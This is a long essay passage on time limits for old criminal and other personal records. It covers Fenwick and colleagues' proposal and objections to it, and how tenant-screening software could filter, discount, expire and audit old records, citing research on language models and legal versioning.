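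Hegel's judge treats a deed as showing what a person is, while Arendt worried that a deed would determine everything that happened to the person afterwards. Fenwick and colleagues fear that AI will combine these dangers. A system calculates a man's probability of reoffending, officials start to think of him as dangerous, and decisions about his bail, parole and work follow from that label. The extra scrutiny then produces new records that seem to confirm the label. Fenwick and colleagues call such a system a "technological hard heart", though they stress that this is a metaphor and that algorithms have no moral attitudes.

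They would implement the general right through four specific rights. Suppose a court convicted Paul of burglary in 2010, and a risk tool rated him high-risk at the time. He has had no convictions since, but in 2026 the police arrest him after a fight, and a judge must decide whether to release him before trial.

- **Limits on the weight of older records.** The burglary would count for less than a recent one, and the court would have to justify relying on it at all.
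- **Re-evaluation.** Paul could accept that the record was accurate but ask the court to reconsider what it means now, using evidence such as his work, treatment and later conduct. The court could still decide against him.
- **Reassessment of inferences.** The "high-risk" label from 2010 would expire after a set period. Nobody could use it as an input to a new score without checking whether it was still justified.
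- **Time limits on use.** After a certain number of years, the law could forbid the court to use the burglary in decisions about bail, while leaving the conviction in the archive.

Parts of the proposal already exist in law. The Kansas law that confined Leroy Hendricks required the state to prove every year that he was still dangerous, which is a demanding form of reassessment. Spent-conviction laws limit how long a conviction can be used. The proposal would extend such protections to risk scores and other inferences. It covers only criminal justice, but the same reasoning could apply to an old social media post. Fenwick and colleagues themselves warn that "this person said X in 2008" can turn into "this person believes X today".

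### Expiry dates and limits on use

An earlier proposal would have deleted the records themselves. In *Delete* (2009), the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger suggested that people set an expiry date whenever they save digital information, and that the computer erase the information after that date. He argued that people had always forgotten most things because remembering took effort, and that cheap storage had reversed this. Setting an expiry date would make people think about how long they needed the information.

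However, someone has to choose an expiry date before knowing what the information will be needed for. An Australian student who set payslips to expire after a year would have lost the evidence against a false Robodebt claim. A company that profits from data has little reason to choose an early date. Deleting its copy would also not remove copies held by others or undo what a model had already learned from the data.

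Fenwick and colleagues avoid some of these problems by separating keeping a record from using it. An archive may keep a record of a conviction for historians, victims or a later investigation into the police, but an official who wants to use it in a bail decision needs a separate justification. They argue that AI makes this distinction more important, because the difficulty of finding paper records once protected people, and the law may now have to provide some of that protection.

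A large advantage of deletion is that a later government can't reverse it. A rule against using old posts could disappear as quickly as the 2021 instruction to American immigration officers to disregard foreigners' speech did, leaving the posts searchable. Limits on use are therefore best reserved for records that people may need later, such as court files. An expiry date is safer for a screening company's copy of someone's old tweets, and hardly anyone would be worse off for it.

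### When old data still predict

One objection to time limits is that old records sometimes predict behavior well, so ignoring them can harm other people. Suppose 1,000 people who stole from an employer twelve years ago apply for jobs handling money, and 2% of them will steal within a year, compared with 1% of other applicants. If employers ignore the convictions and hire all 1,000, ten more of their hires will steal that year than if they had hired other applicants. If they reject all 1,000, they will turn away 980 people who would not have stolen that year.

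Many people would accept ten extra thefts to give 980 others a chance of work, but few would accept ten extra cases of child abuse for the same reason. Fenwick and colleagues allow for this difference, saying that information may stay relevant for longer if it is used to protect vulnerable people or concerns an offence closely related to the risk in question. They also say that ignoring all past behaviour would be irresponsible.

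The same rule can often serve both accuracy and forgiveness. The risk of reoffending usually falls with time, so giving less weight to an old conviction can make a model's predictions both more lenient and more accurate. Re-evaluating a person could also improve predictions, because it adds information about their life since the conviction. Accuracy and forgiveness conflict only when the law forbids using an old fact that would still improve the prediction. This could happen if Germany shortened the storage period for settled debts.

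In such cases, Fenwick and colleagues reply that accuracy can't determine how long a past act should count. A correct average for a group may hide evidence that one member has changed, and people may become more likely to offend because a prediction has excluded them from work and housing. These are good reasons to distrust some predictions, but ignoring a sound one still does harm, and in Chile some of that harm fell on poor people who had never defaulted. The proposal doesn't estimate such harm or decide who will bear it, and a legislature that sets a time limit should do both.

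### Victims, voters and the powerful

Others, such as the victim, may want an offender's record to last. A victim may not want to forgive, and it isn't clear that the state has any right to do so on the victim's behalf. Fenwick and colleagues reply that states already give up justified grievances through pardons, amnesties and bankruptcy, none of which requires any particular emotion. They also say that nobody should use forgiveness to tell victims to keep quiet. Under their proposal, a court could not go on using Paul's burglary against him, even if the victim never stopped blaming him.

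The proposal is less like Hegel's idea of forgiveness than it first appears, because in Hegel's account the judge forgives in response to a confession. A time limit on use would protect even someone who had never admitted anything or shown regret. This is probably unavoidable, since people could fake remorse if a rule rewarded it. But it makes the limit easier to defend as a restriction on institutional power than as forgiveness.

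The case for a time limit is weakest for people who hold or seek power. Fenwick and colleagues accept that public exposure can be necessary when powerful people have escaped responsibility. If a candidate for parliament took a bribe twenty years ago, voters can reasonably want to know. An archived record helps them only if journalists can search the archive and publish what they find. A law could therefore limit which records employers and landlords may use, but leave news reporting and political debate unrestricted.

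### How quickly a record should lose weight

Fenwick and colleagues deliberately leave open how fast the weight of an old record should fall, arguing that no universal formula is possible because offences and decisions differ. But they say that 15 years without offending should make a real difference to an assessment.

A right to diminishing weight means little unless it specifies a rate. If an old conviction lost half its weight every five years, it would have an eighth left after fifteen years. If it lost 1% of its remaining weight each year, it would still have 86% left after the same period. A company could choose the slower rate and correctly say that the weight of its old records was diminishing.

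Requiring institutions to justify their reliance on old records would help, because a company would have to defend the 86%. To defend a prediction, it could cite evidence such as the New York study of how quickly the risk of a new arrest falls. But such evidence can't settle when a sound prediction should be set aside to give someone a fresh start. That is a political choice, and a legislature could make it by setting a number of years for each kind of decision. A fixed period is too harsh for some people and too lenient for others, but at least everyone can find out when it ends.

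### When there was nothing to forgive

Forgiveness also implies that somebody did wrong. Fenwick and colleagues say this, and add that the right response to a wrongful conviction is to correct the record and clear the person's name. They do not discuss people like Martin, whom a court correctly convicted in 1984 under an unjust law. In 2016 George Montague, who had a 1974 conviction for gross indecency, asked the British government for an apology instead of a pardon. He said that accepting a pardon would mean accepting that he had been guilty.

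Gradually reducing the weight of such a conviction would be wrong for the same reason. If Parliament has decided that the old law was unjust, the conviction should stop counting at once, however recent it is. Germany quashed the judgments, which reflects this better than any form of forgiveness could.

The theory also fits poorly with acts that became unacceptable only after they were done. Martin followed his school's rules when he caned the boy in 1980. He may now regret it, or he may think he has nothing to be forgiven for because he did what the school expected. Many people who go bankrupt have done nothing wrong either, and simply lost a job or fell ill.

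The shoplifting fine fits the idea of forgiveness best of Martin's three records, because theft was wrong in 1986 and still is. But the proposed time limits don't depend on forgiveness. A law could set a ten-year limit on the age of any record that letting agents use, and nobody would have to decide whether the person had done wrong.

### Making software stop counting a fact

Supporters of algorithms point out that outsiders can inspect a model's inputs and aims more easily than a parole board's reasoning. Fenwick and colleagues agree, and use the point to support their proposal. "A human judge cannot be made to stop weighing what she remembers," they write, but developers can build a model so that a classification expires unless somebody deliberately produces it again. A German judge who has read about a conviction the court may no longer use must try to ignore it, a problem that doesn't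 arise for a program that never receives the conviction.

The comparison is a little unfair to judges, since a court can also keep a sealed record out of the file before the judge sees it. Proxies can undo the expiry of old data. If landlords turned Paul away for years because of the "high-risk" label, a new model may still rate him high-risk based on the series of hostels in his address history.

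## How time limits could be built into an AI system

To stop its software from counting an old fact, a company has to know when the fact happened, whether the law still allows its use, and which later scores relied on it. Ordinary databases and fixed rules could handle most of this without AI. Such a system could put into practice the four rights that Fenwick and colleagues proposed.

Suppose Carla applies for a flat in December 2026, in an American state that has legalised cannabis and sets no limit of its own on how far back landlords may look. The letting agent's software finds four entries:

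- a 1998 conviction for possessing cannabis;
- a conviction for a theft in December 2009;
- a 2016 post urging her neighbours to withhold rent until their landlord fixed the heating;
- rent that she paid three weeks late in December 2025.

The software gives each entry points and refuses anyone who reaches 50. If it counted all four in full, Carla would have 100. (The points and rules are invented.)

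### Dates and versions of the law

Each record would include the date of the act, the date it was recorded and the rule in force when the act took place. Carla's theft happened in 2009, but the screening company's copy dates from December 2019, when a data broker bought the court's files. Software that calculated the theft's age from the copy's date would treat it as ten years more recent than it was. The record needs the rule because legal categories change. Many American states have raised the value at which theft becomes a felony, so a "felony theft" from 2009 may be a misdemeanour by today's standard.

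The system also needs a table of rules that keeps the old versions when the law changes. The table must record whether each repeal was an abrogation or an annulment. Abrogation ends a rule for the future and leaves most of its past effects in place, as Germany did with cannabis possession. Annulment also cancels the past effects, much as Germany did when it quashed convictions for homosexual acts.

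*Changing Legal Systems*, by Governatori and Rotolo, uses two timelines, one for when a rule applies and one for the version of the legal system from which somebody looks back. In its example, people with incomes above $100,000 face a top tax rate of 50% until an amendment on 15 February cuts it to 30%. The same person's top rate is 50% when calculated on 20 January and 30% when calculated after the amendment, and both answers are correct for their dates. An auditor needs the same ability to look back, because a landlord who rejected Carla in 2010 over the cannabis conviction should be judged by the table as it stood in 2010.

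Simpler methods that just add or remove a rule have trouble with retroactive changes, though Rotolo (2010) found in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* that they can handle some of these changes under certain restrictions.

de Martim (2025), in *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms*, describes how to store such a table, using Brazil's constitution, which has had more than a hundred amendments. Each article has its own chain of versions, so a program can rebuild the wording for any date. The model also separates the date when a law enters into force from the dates of the events it covers. A tax law in force in October may apply only to income from January, while a more lenient criminal law can reach back to acts committed before it existed. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) separates three questions that such a table should answer about any date: what the text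 was, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to events on that date.

Someone still has to decide which version applies. The query system in *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) returns every version valid on a given date but does not choose among them. For Carla's application, a lawyer could add a fixed rule to the table, for example that the milder of the old and new versions always applies.

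### Why a language model should not choose the law

Language models have often been wrong about which law applied, though asking one would be easier. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes. Courts still had to apply the old statutes to many earlier events. The researchers asked nine models to name the provisions that governed samples of these cases. With extended reasoning where available, all nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the old law did.

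Most of the errors came from citing the new code in an old case. Yet the models usually identified which version a provision came from, and correctly answered more than 80% of multiple-choice questions about when each version applies. They often failed to apply this information to the cases. A short hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to around 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

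Models also make the opposite mistake. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) cites LawShift, a 2025 test in which models often failed to adjust their judgments after a statute changed.

Models are much better at arithmetic with dates than at identifying which version of a law applied on a given date. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 correctly calculated the number of days between two events 98% of the time, but identified the version of a statute in force on a given date only 60% of the time. The best model scored 83 out of 100 on whether the time limit for a lawsuit had expired, but that test had only 109 questions.

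*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains the most useful result for a screening system. In one of its 312 questions about German law, police in March 2017 ordered a blood test for a driver without asking an available judge. This was unlawful at the time but became lawful that August. On questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 alone reached the right outcome 35% of the time. It reached 81% when a program first extracted the date from the question and then gave the model only provisions in force on that date. With web search it reached 64%, and across the models web search worked noticeably worse on older cases than on recent ones.

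Companies have since released newer models, which may do better. But a table gives the same answer every time, and a lawyer can correct a wrong entry once for everybody.

### Filtering records before the model sees them

Next, a filter checks whether the agent may use each record for this decision. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which tag data with its allowed purposes when it is collected and check every query against the tags. A database could mark a conviction as usable for choosing a childminder but not a tenant.

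In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind for the documents of an invented clinic. It blocks anything the rules don't expressly allow, and its decision doesn't depend on how a request is worded, so rephrasing a request can't get around the rules. It followed its rules in all 2,520 combinations of a person and a document.

The hard part was labelling the documents. Language models correctly identified how sensitive a document was in 78% to 86% of cases, but some reproduced the list of people allowed to read it in as few as 23%. The researchers had written those lists, so a different list wasn't necessarily wrong. However, when the models labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. On a separate set of cases from American court rulings about medical privacy, the most accurate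 setup still allowed 11 of 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. People should therefore write the rules on permitted use and be answerable for them.

Suppose the rules for tenancies block convictions for conduct that is now legal. Suppose they also block any record other than a conviction once it is seven years old, as federal law already does for most background reports. Carla's 2016 post is then old enough to be blocked. Her 1998 conviction is harder to decide, because the entry doesn't give the amount of cannabis and the state has legalised only small amounts. A filter that refuses by default blocks the entry until somebody shows that she had more than the legal limit. Under the German procedure, Carla would have had to apply and wait for a prosecutor to check.

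The filter also has to cover free text. If a former landlord's reference mentions "her drug conviction" and the agent pastes the letter into a chatbot, the model receives the information that the filter removed. Giving the model only specific fields, such as monthly income and the number of late payments, would be safer.

### Letting the remaining records lose weight

The theft and the late payment pass the filter, but they count for less as they age. A simple formula is

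weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

where the half-life is the time a record takes to lose half its weight. With a four-year half-life, a theft keeps 50% of its weight after four years and 25% after eight. Carla's is 17 years old, so it keeps 2^(−17/4), or about 5%. If the software measured its age from the 2019 copy, it would keep about 30%.

| Record | Points when new | Filter | Half-life | Weight left | Points counted |
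|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 cannabis conviction | 30 | Blocked: now legal | – | – | 0 |
| 2009 theft conviction | 40 | Allowed | 4 years | 5% | 2 |
| 2016 post | 10 | Blocked: over seven years old | – | – | 0 |
| 2025 late payment | 20 | Allowed | 2 years | 71% | 14 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 16 |

Carla now has well under 50 points, nearly all of them from the late payment, which is the most recent entry and the one most relevant to renting a flat.

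Reducing the weight of an old conviction is easy in a points table. A machine-learning model has no fixed number of points for theft, so its developer would have to supply the reduced weight as an input and then check that the output falls as intended. Telling a language model to give a conviction 5% of its normal weight does not guarantee that it will.

### Choosing a half-life or a cut-off

The half-life should be based on evidence about the risk that worries the landlord. Suppose tenants with a year-old theft conviction cause serious losses eight percentage points more often than similar tenants without one. If the difference is four points when the conviction is five years old and two points when it is nine years old, the extra risk halves every four years, so a four-year half-life would be accurate.

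The New York study of arrests is a starting point, and it supports different half-lives for different offences. But it measured years without a new arrest, which is not quite the same as the age of a record. If Carla had stolen again in 2024, the two thefts might suggest a habit, and the system could reasonably count the age of both from 2024. The study also covered only arrests, and a person who might steal from a shop may still pay the rent on time.

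Research on fairness uses the same formula for a different purpose. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) consider how to share things out repeatedly. In one example, Alice is the only recipient for ten rounds, and then Bob arrives. A program that counts every past round in full may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. If the program multiplies the weight of past allocations by 0.9 each round, that weight halves in about 6.6 rounds and Alice gets her turn sooner.

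In simulations with ten recipients, learning programs that kept full totals did no better over 10,000 rounds than programs with no memory, because the totals grew too large to learn from. Discounting avoided this. The research concerns what people have received, so a court or landlord can't use it to decide how quickly to discount something a person did wrong.

A hard cut-off is sometimes better than a half-life, because a weight that keeps halving never reaches zero. If Carla's other records had come to 48 points, the two points still left from the theft after 17 years would have been enough to refuse her. A cut-off also suits fresh starts and abolished offences, where the legislature has decided that a record should stop counting, whatever it might predict.

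The drawback is that a record counts in full one day and not at all the next. A system can combine the two methods. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, lets memories fade and treats them as forgotten when 5% or less remains. With a four-year half-life, a record reaches that point after about 17 years and three months, so Carla's theft would drop out in March 2027.

### Making old conclusions expire

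Suppose a screening company labelled Carla "high risk" in 2021 because of her two convictions. Blocking the cannabis conviction now does not change that label. The system should therefore store each inference with its date, the records behind it and an expiry date, perhaps a year later. When the label expires, or when the filter blocks one of those records, the software has to calculate a new one from the records that remain.

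AI agents that keep a long-term memory of their users have the same problem. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant her new door code. The assistant writes a summary of the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If she deletes her message, the code is still in both the summary and the profile. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a subtler version, in which later replies let a reader work out a user's location after the messages stating it are gone.

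Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key calculated from the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying the key to an original message therefore also makes any summaries and profiles written from it unreadable, even in backups. The researchers planted secrets in test conversations and then had the system forget them. Someone with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, but none after this method.

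It also destroys memories that merely drew on the same material. If users delete 1% of their messages at random, a summary based on four messages has a 4% chance of being lost (1 − 0.99^4), and one based on 130 has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130). The measured losses were close, at 3.8% for memories written from four messages and 73% for those written from whole conversations and earlier summaries. The model can use the remaining messages to rewrite the memories it lost. These losses are a reason for a screening company to base each score on a short list of records.

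The method can't delete copies that someone has already taken out of the system, and removing what a model learned in training would require machine unlearning. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), researchers have studied deletion from models' weights much more than deletion from agents' memories. That is beginning to change. *MemCut* (2026), for example, provides 456 hand-written secrets for testing whether a fact can still be recovered after a user asks an agent to forget it.

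### Why agents' forgetting rules don't suit records about people

Many agents also give older memories less weight, but they usually measure age in a way that would be harmful in a screening system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that age is often counted from the last time the agent used a memory, so frequently used memories count as recent however old they are. This makes sense for an assistant, since a fact it needed yesterday may be useful today. But if another landlord had looked up Carla's theft in December 2025, the theft would now have 84% of its original weight instead of 5%, and each rejection would make the next one more likely.

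In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combine the same kind of clock with deletion on request. They tested their system on hundreds of thousands of interactions with a customer service assistant at China Mobile, a phone company, and reported that it found memories 8.5% more efficiently and kept less useless material. *FadeMem* (2026) makes important memories fade more slowly, and its evaluation covered 30 days. Neither result helps decide how much a 17-year-old conviction should count.

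Zep, another memory system, has a more suitable approach. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) explains that Zep gives each fact a period of validity, so a newer fact can replace an older one without erasing it. A screening system could use this to record that one company considered Carla "high risk" from 2021 to 2022, and that nobody may treat the label as current.

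### Requiring a reason

The agent would have to log a reason before relying on any record more than five years old. Dorri and Zwick (2025) recommend this sort of deliberate friction in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, where a company would need fresh consent or a new justification before putting old data to a risky use. They haven't tested whether it works.

A good reason would connect the record to the decision. The agent might write that the tenant would hold keys to other residents' storage rooms, which would make the theft relevant. "Company policy" would not be enough. If the agent can't think of a reason, the software leaves the theft out and Carla's score drops from 16 to 14, which doesn't change the outcome. Software could generate plausible reasons, so an auditor should look for the same sentence in thousands of files.

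The log is itself a privacy risk because it lists people with old records. It should identify each record by number rather than repeat its contents, and the company should delete each entry once the applicant's deadline to complain has passed.

### Testing whether a barred record still counts

The basic test is whether adding a barred record changes the system's output. An auditor could take 1,000 applications, add a 1998 cannabis conviction to a copy of each, and run both versions. A points table should give identical results. A language model may answer differently each time, so the auditor would have to run each version repeatedly and check that any difference between them is no larger than chance would produce. The auditor should insert the conviction where data first enter the system, such as the feed from the courts, because a test that starts after the filter for barred records would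 miss any fault in that filter.

For records that may still count, the auditor can change the date and leave everything else alone. Carla's theft should add 28 points when it is two years old, 14 at six years, 7 at ten and 2 at seventeen. If changing only the date the theft was recorded changes the score, the software is measuring age from the wrong date.

But a system can pass both tests and still penalise people for barred records through proxies. Suppose an employer found Carla's cannabis conviction in 2023 and withdrew a job offer, and she was then out of work for 14 months. The letting agent's software adds 15 points for an employment gap of more than a year, which restores half of the 30 points that the filter removed. Inserting a conviction into somebody else's file won't reveal this, because the test doesn't also add the employment gap that a real conviction might have caused.

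The auditor could look for proxies by training a separate model to predict the barred conviction from the remaining information. If the predictions are good, the auditor can remove the most revealing fields one at a time and see how the scores change for people with and without the conviction. A regulator or university would have to hold the data on who has barred records, as with SCHUFA's deleted discharges.

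A company might defend counting the gap by showing that gaps predict unpaid rent even among people with no barred record. That would be a fair argument for counting gaps in general, but counting Carla's would still treat her badly. The agent could invite applicants to explain gaps, but Carla could explain hers only by revealing the conviction.

### What nobody has tried on real applicants

Fixed cut-offs have been used the longest in real decisions. For decades, credit bureaus have had to drop old entries, and economists have measured what happened to borrowers afterwards. Ordinary databases also commonly control who may see which records. But there seems to be no published trial that combines falling weights, expiring scores and logged reasons in decisions about homes or jobs. The tests of language models, for example, used real Chinese court judgments, but the models' answers did not affect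 the parties.

A large landlord could begin by running the new system alongside its existing one without acting on the results. This would show how many decisions would change, but not whether the new ones were better, because the landlord can't observe how refused applicants would have behaved as tenants, just as courts can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. To find out, the landlord would have to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse, chosen at random. A city or charity could insure the landlord against losses during the trial. Offering similar insurance to American businesses made more of them willing to hire people with criminal records.

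### What a regulator could require

Companies are unlikely to adopt all this voluntarily, since they would bear the cost and applicants would get most of the benefit. A regulator could begin by barring companies from using a record against anyone unless they know when the act happened. Data brokers would then have a reason to supply that date, because undated records would be worth less.

The law could also set a default expiry period for each kind of decision. A company that wanted to use records for longer would have to show the regulator evidence of the risk and explain why it outweighs the harm to applicants. Inferences should expire sooner than the records behind them, because they are easy to recalculate. The duties should fall mainly on the companies that sell screening software, because a small letting agent can't audit a model. These time limits wouldn't stop a landlord from searching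 for Carla's name online, which would need a separate rule on what landlords may consider.

A regulator also needs access to the system. Inspectors could submit invented applications through the normal channels without warning the company, some containing barred records or records with changed dates. Dorri and Zwick suggest surprise inspections of how companies use their logs, as well as public reports on their memory policies. Companies would have to keep earlier versions of their rules and models for as long as applicants can challenge a decision, so that it would be possible to reconstruct why the software refused them.

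Some records should last longer. A school needs to know about a sexual offence against a child from thirty years ago, and few people would want a serious violent crime to be excluded from every decision after seven years. The legislature should write these exceptions, naming both the offences and the decisions they affect, so that an exception for schools does not give a letting agent access to the same record. The developer should then put them in the table of permitted uses. If the software determined which cases were serious enough, the exceptions would have no clear limit.

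Exceptions tend to multiply because each one seems reasonable when somebody proposes it. The legislature could therefore give each exception an end date, after which it lapses unless renewed. Cristiani (2017) extended Governatori and Rotolo's logic to laws with end dates, including cases where a legislature later moves the date forward or back.
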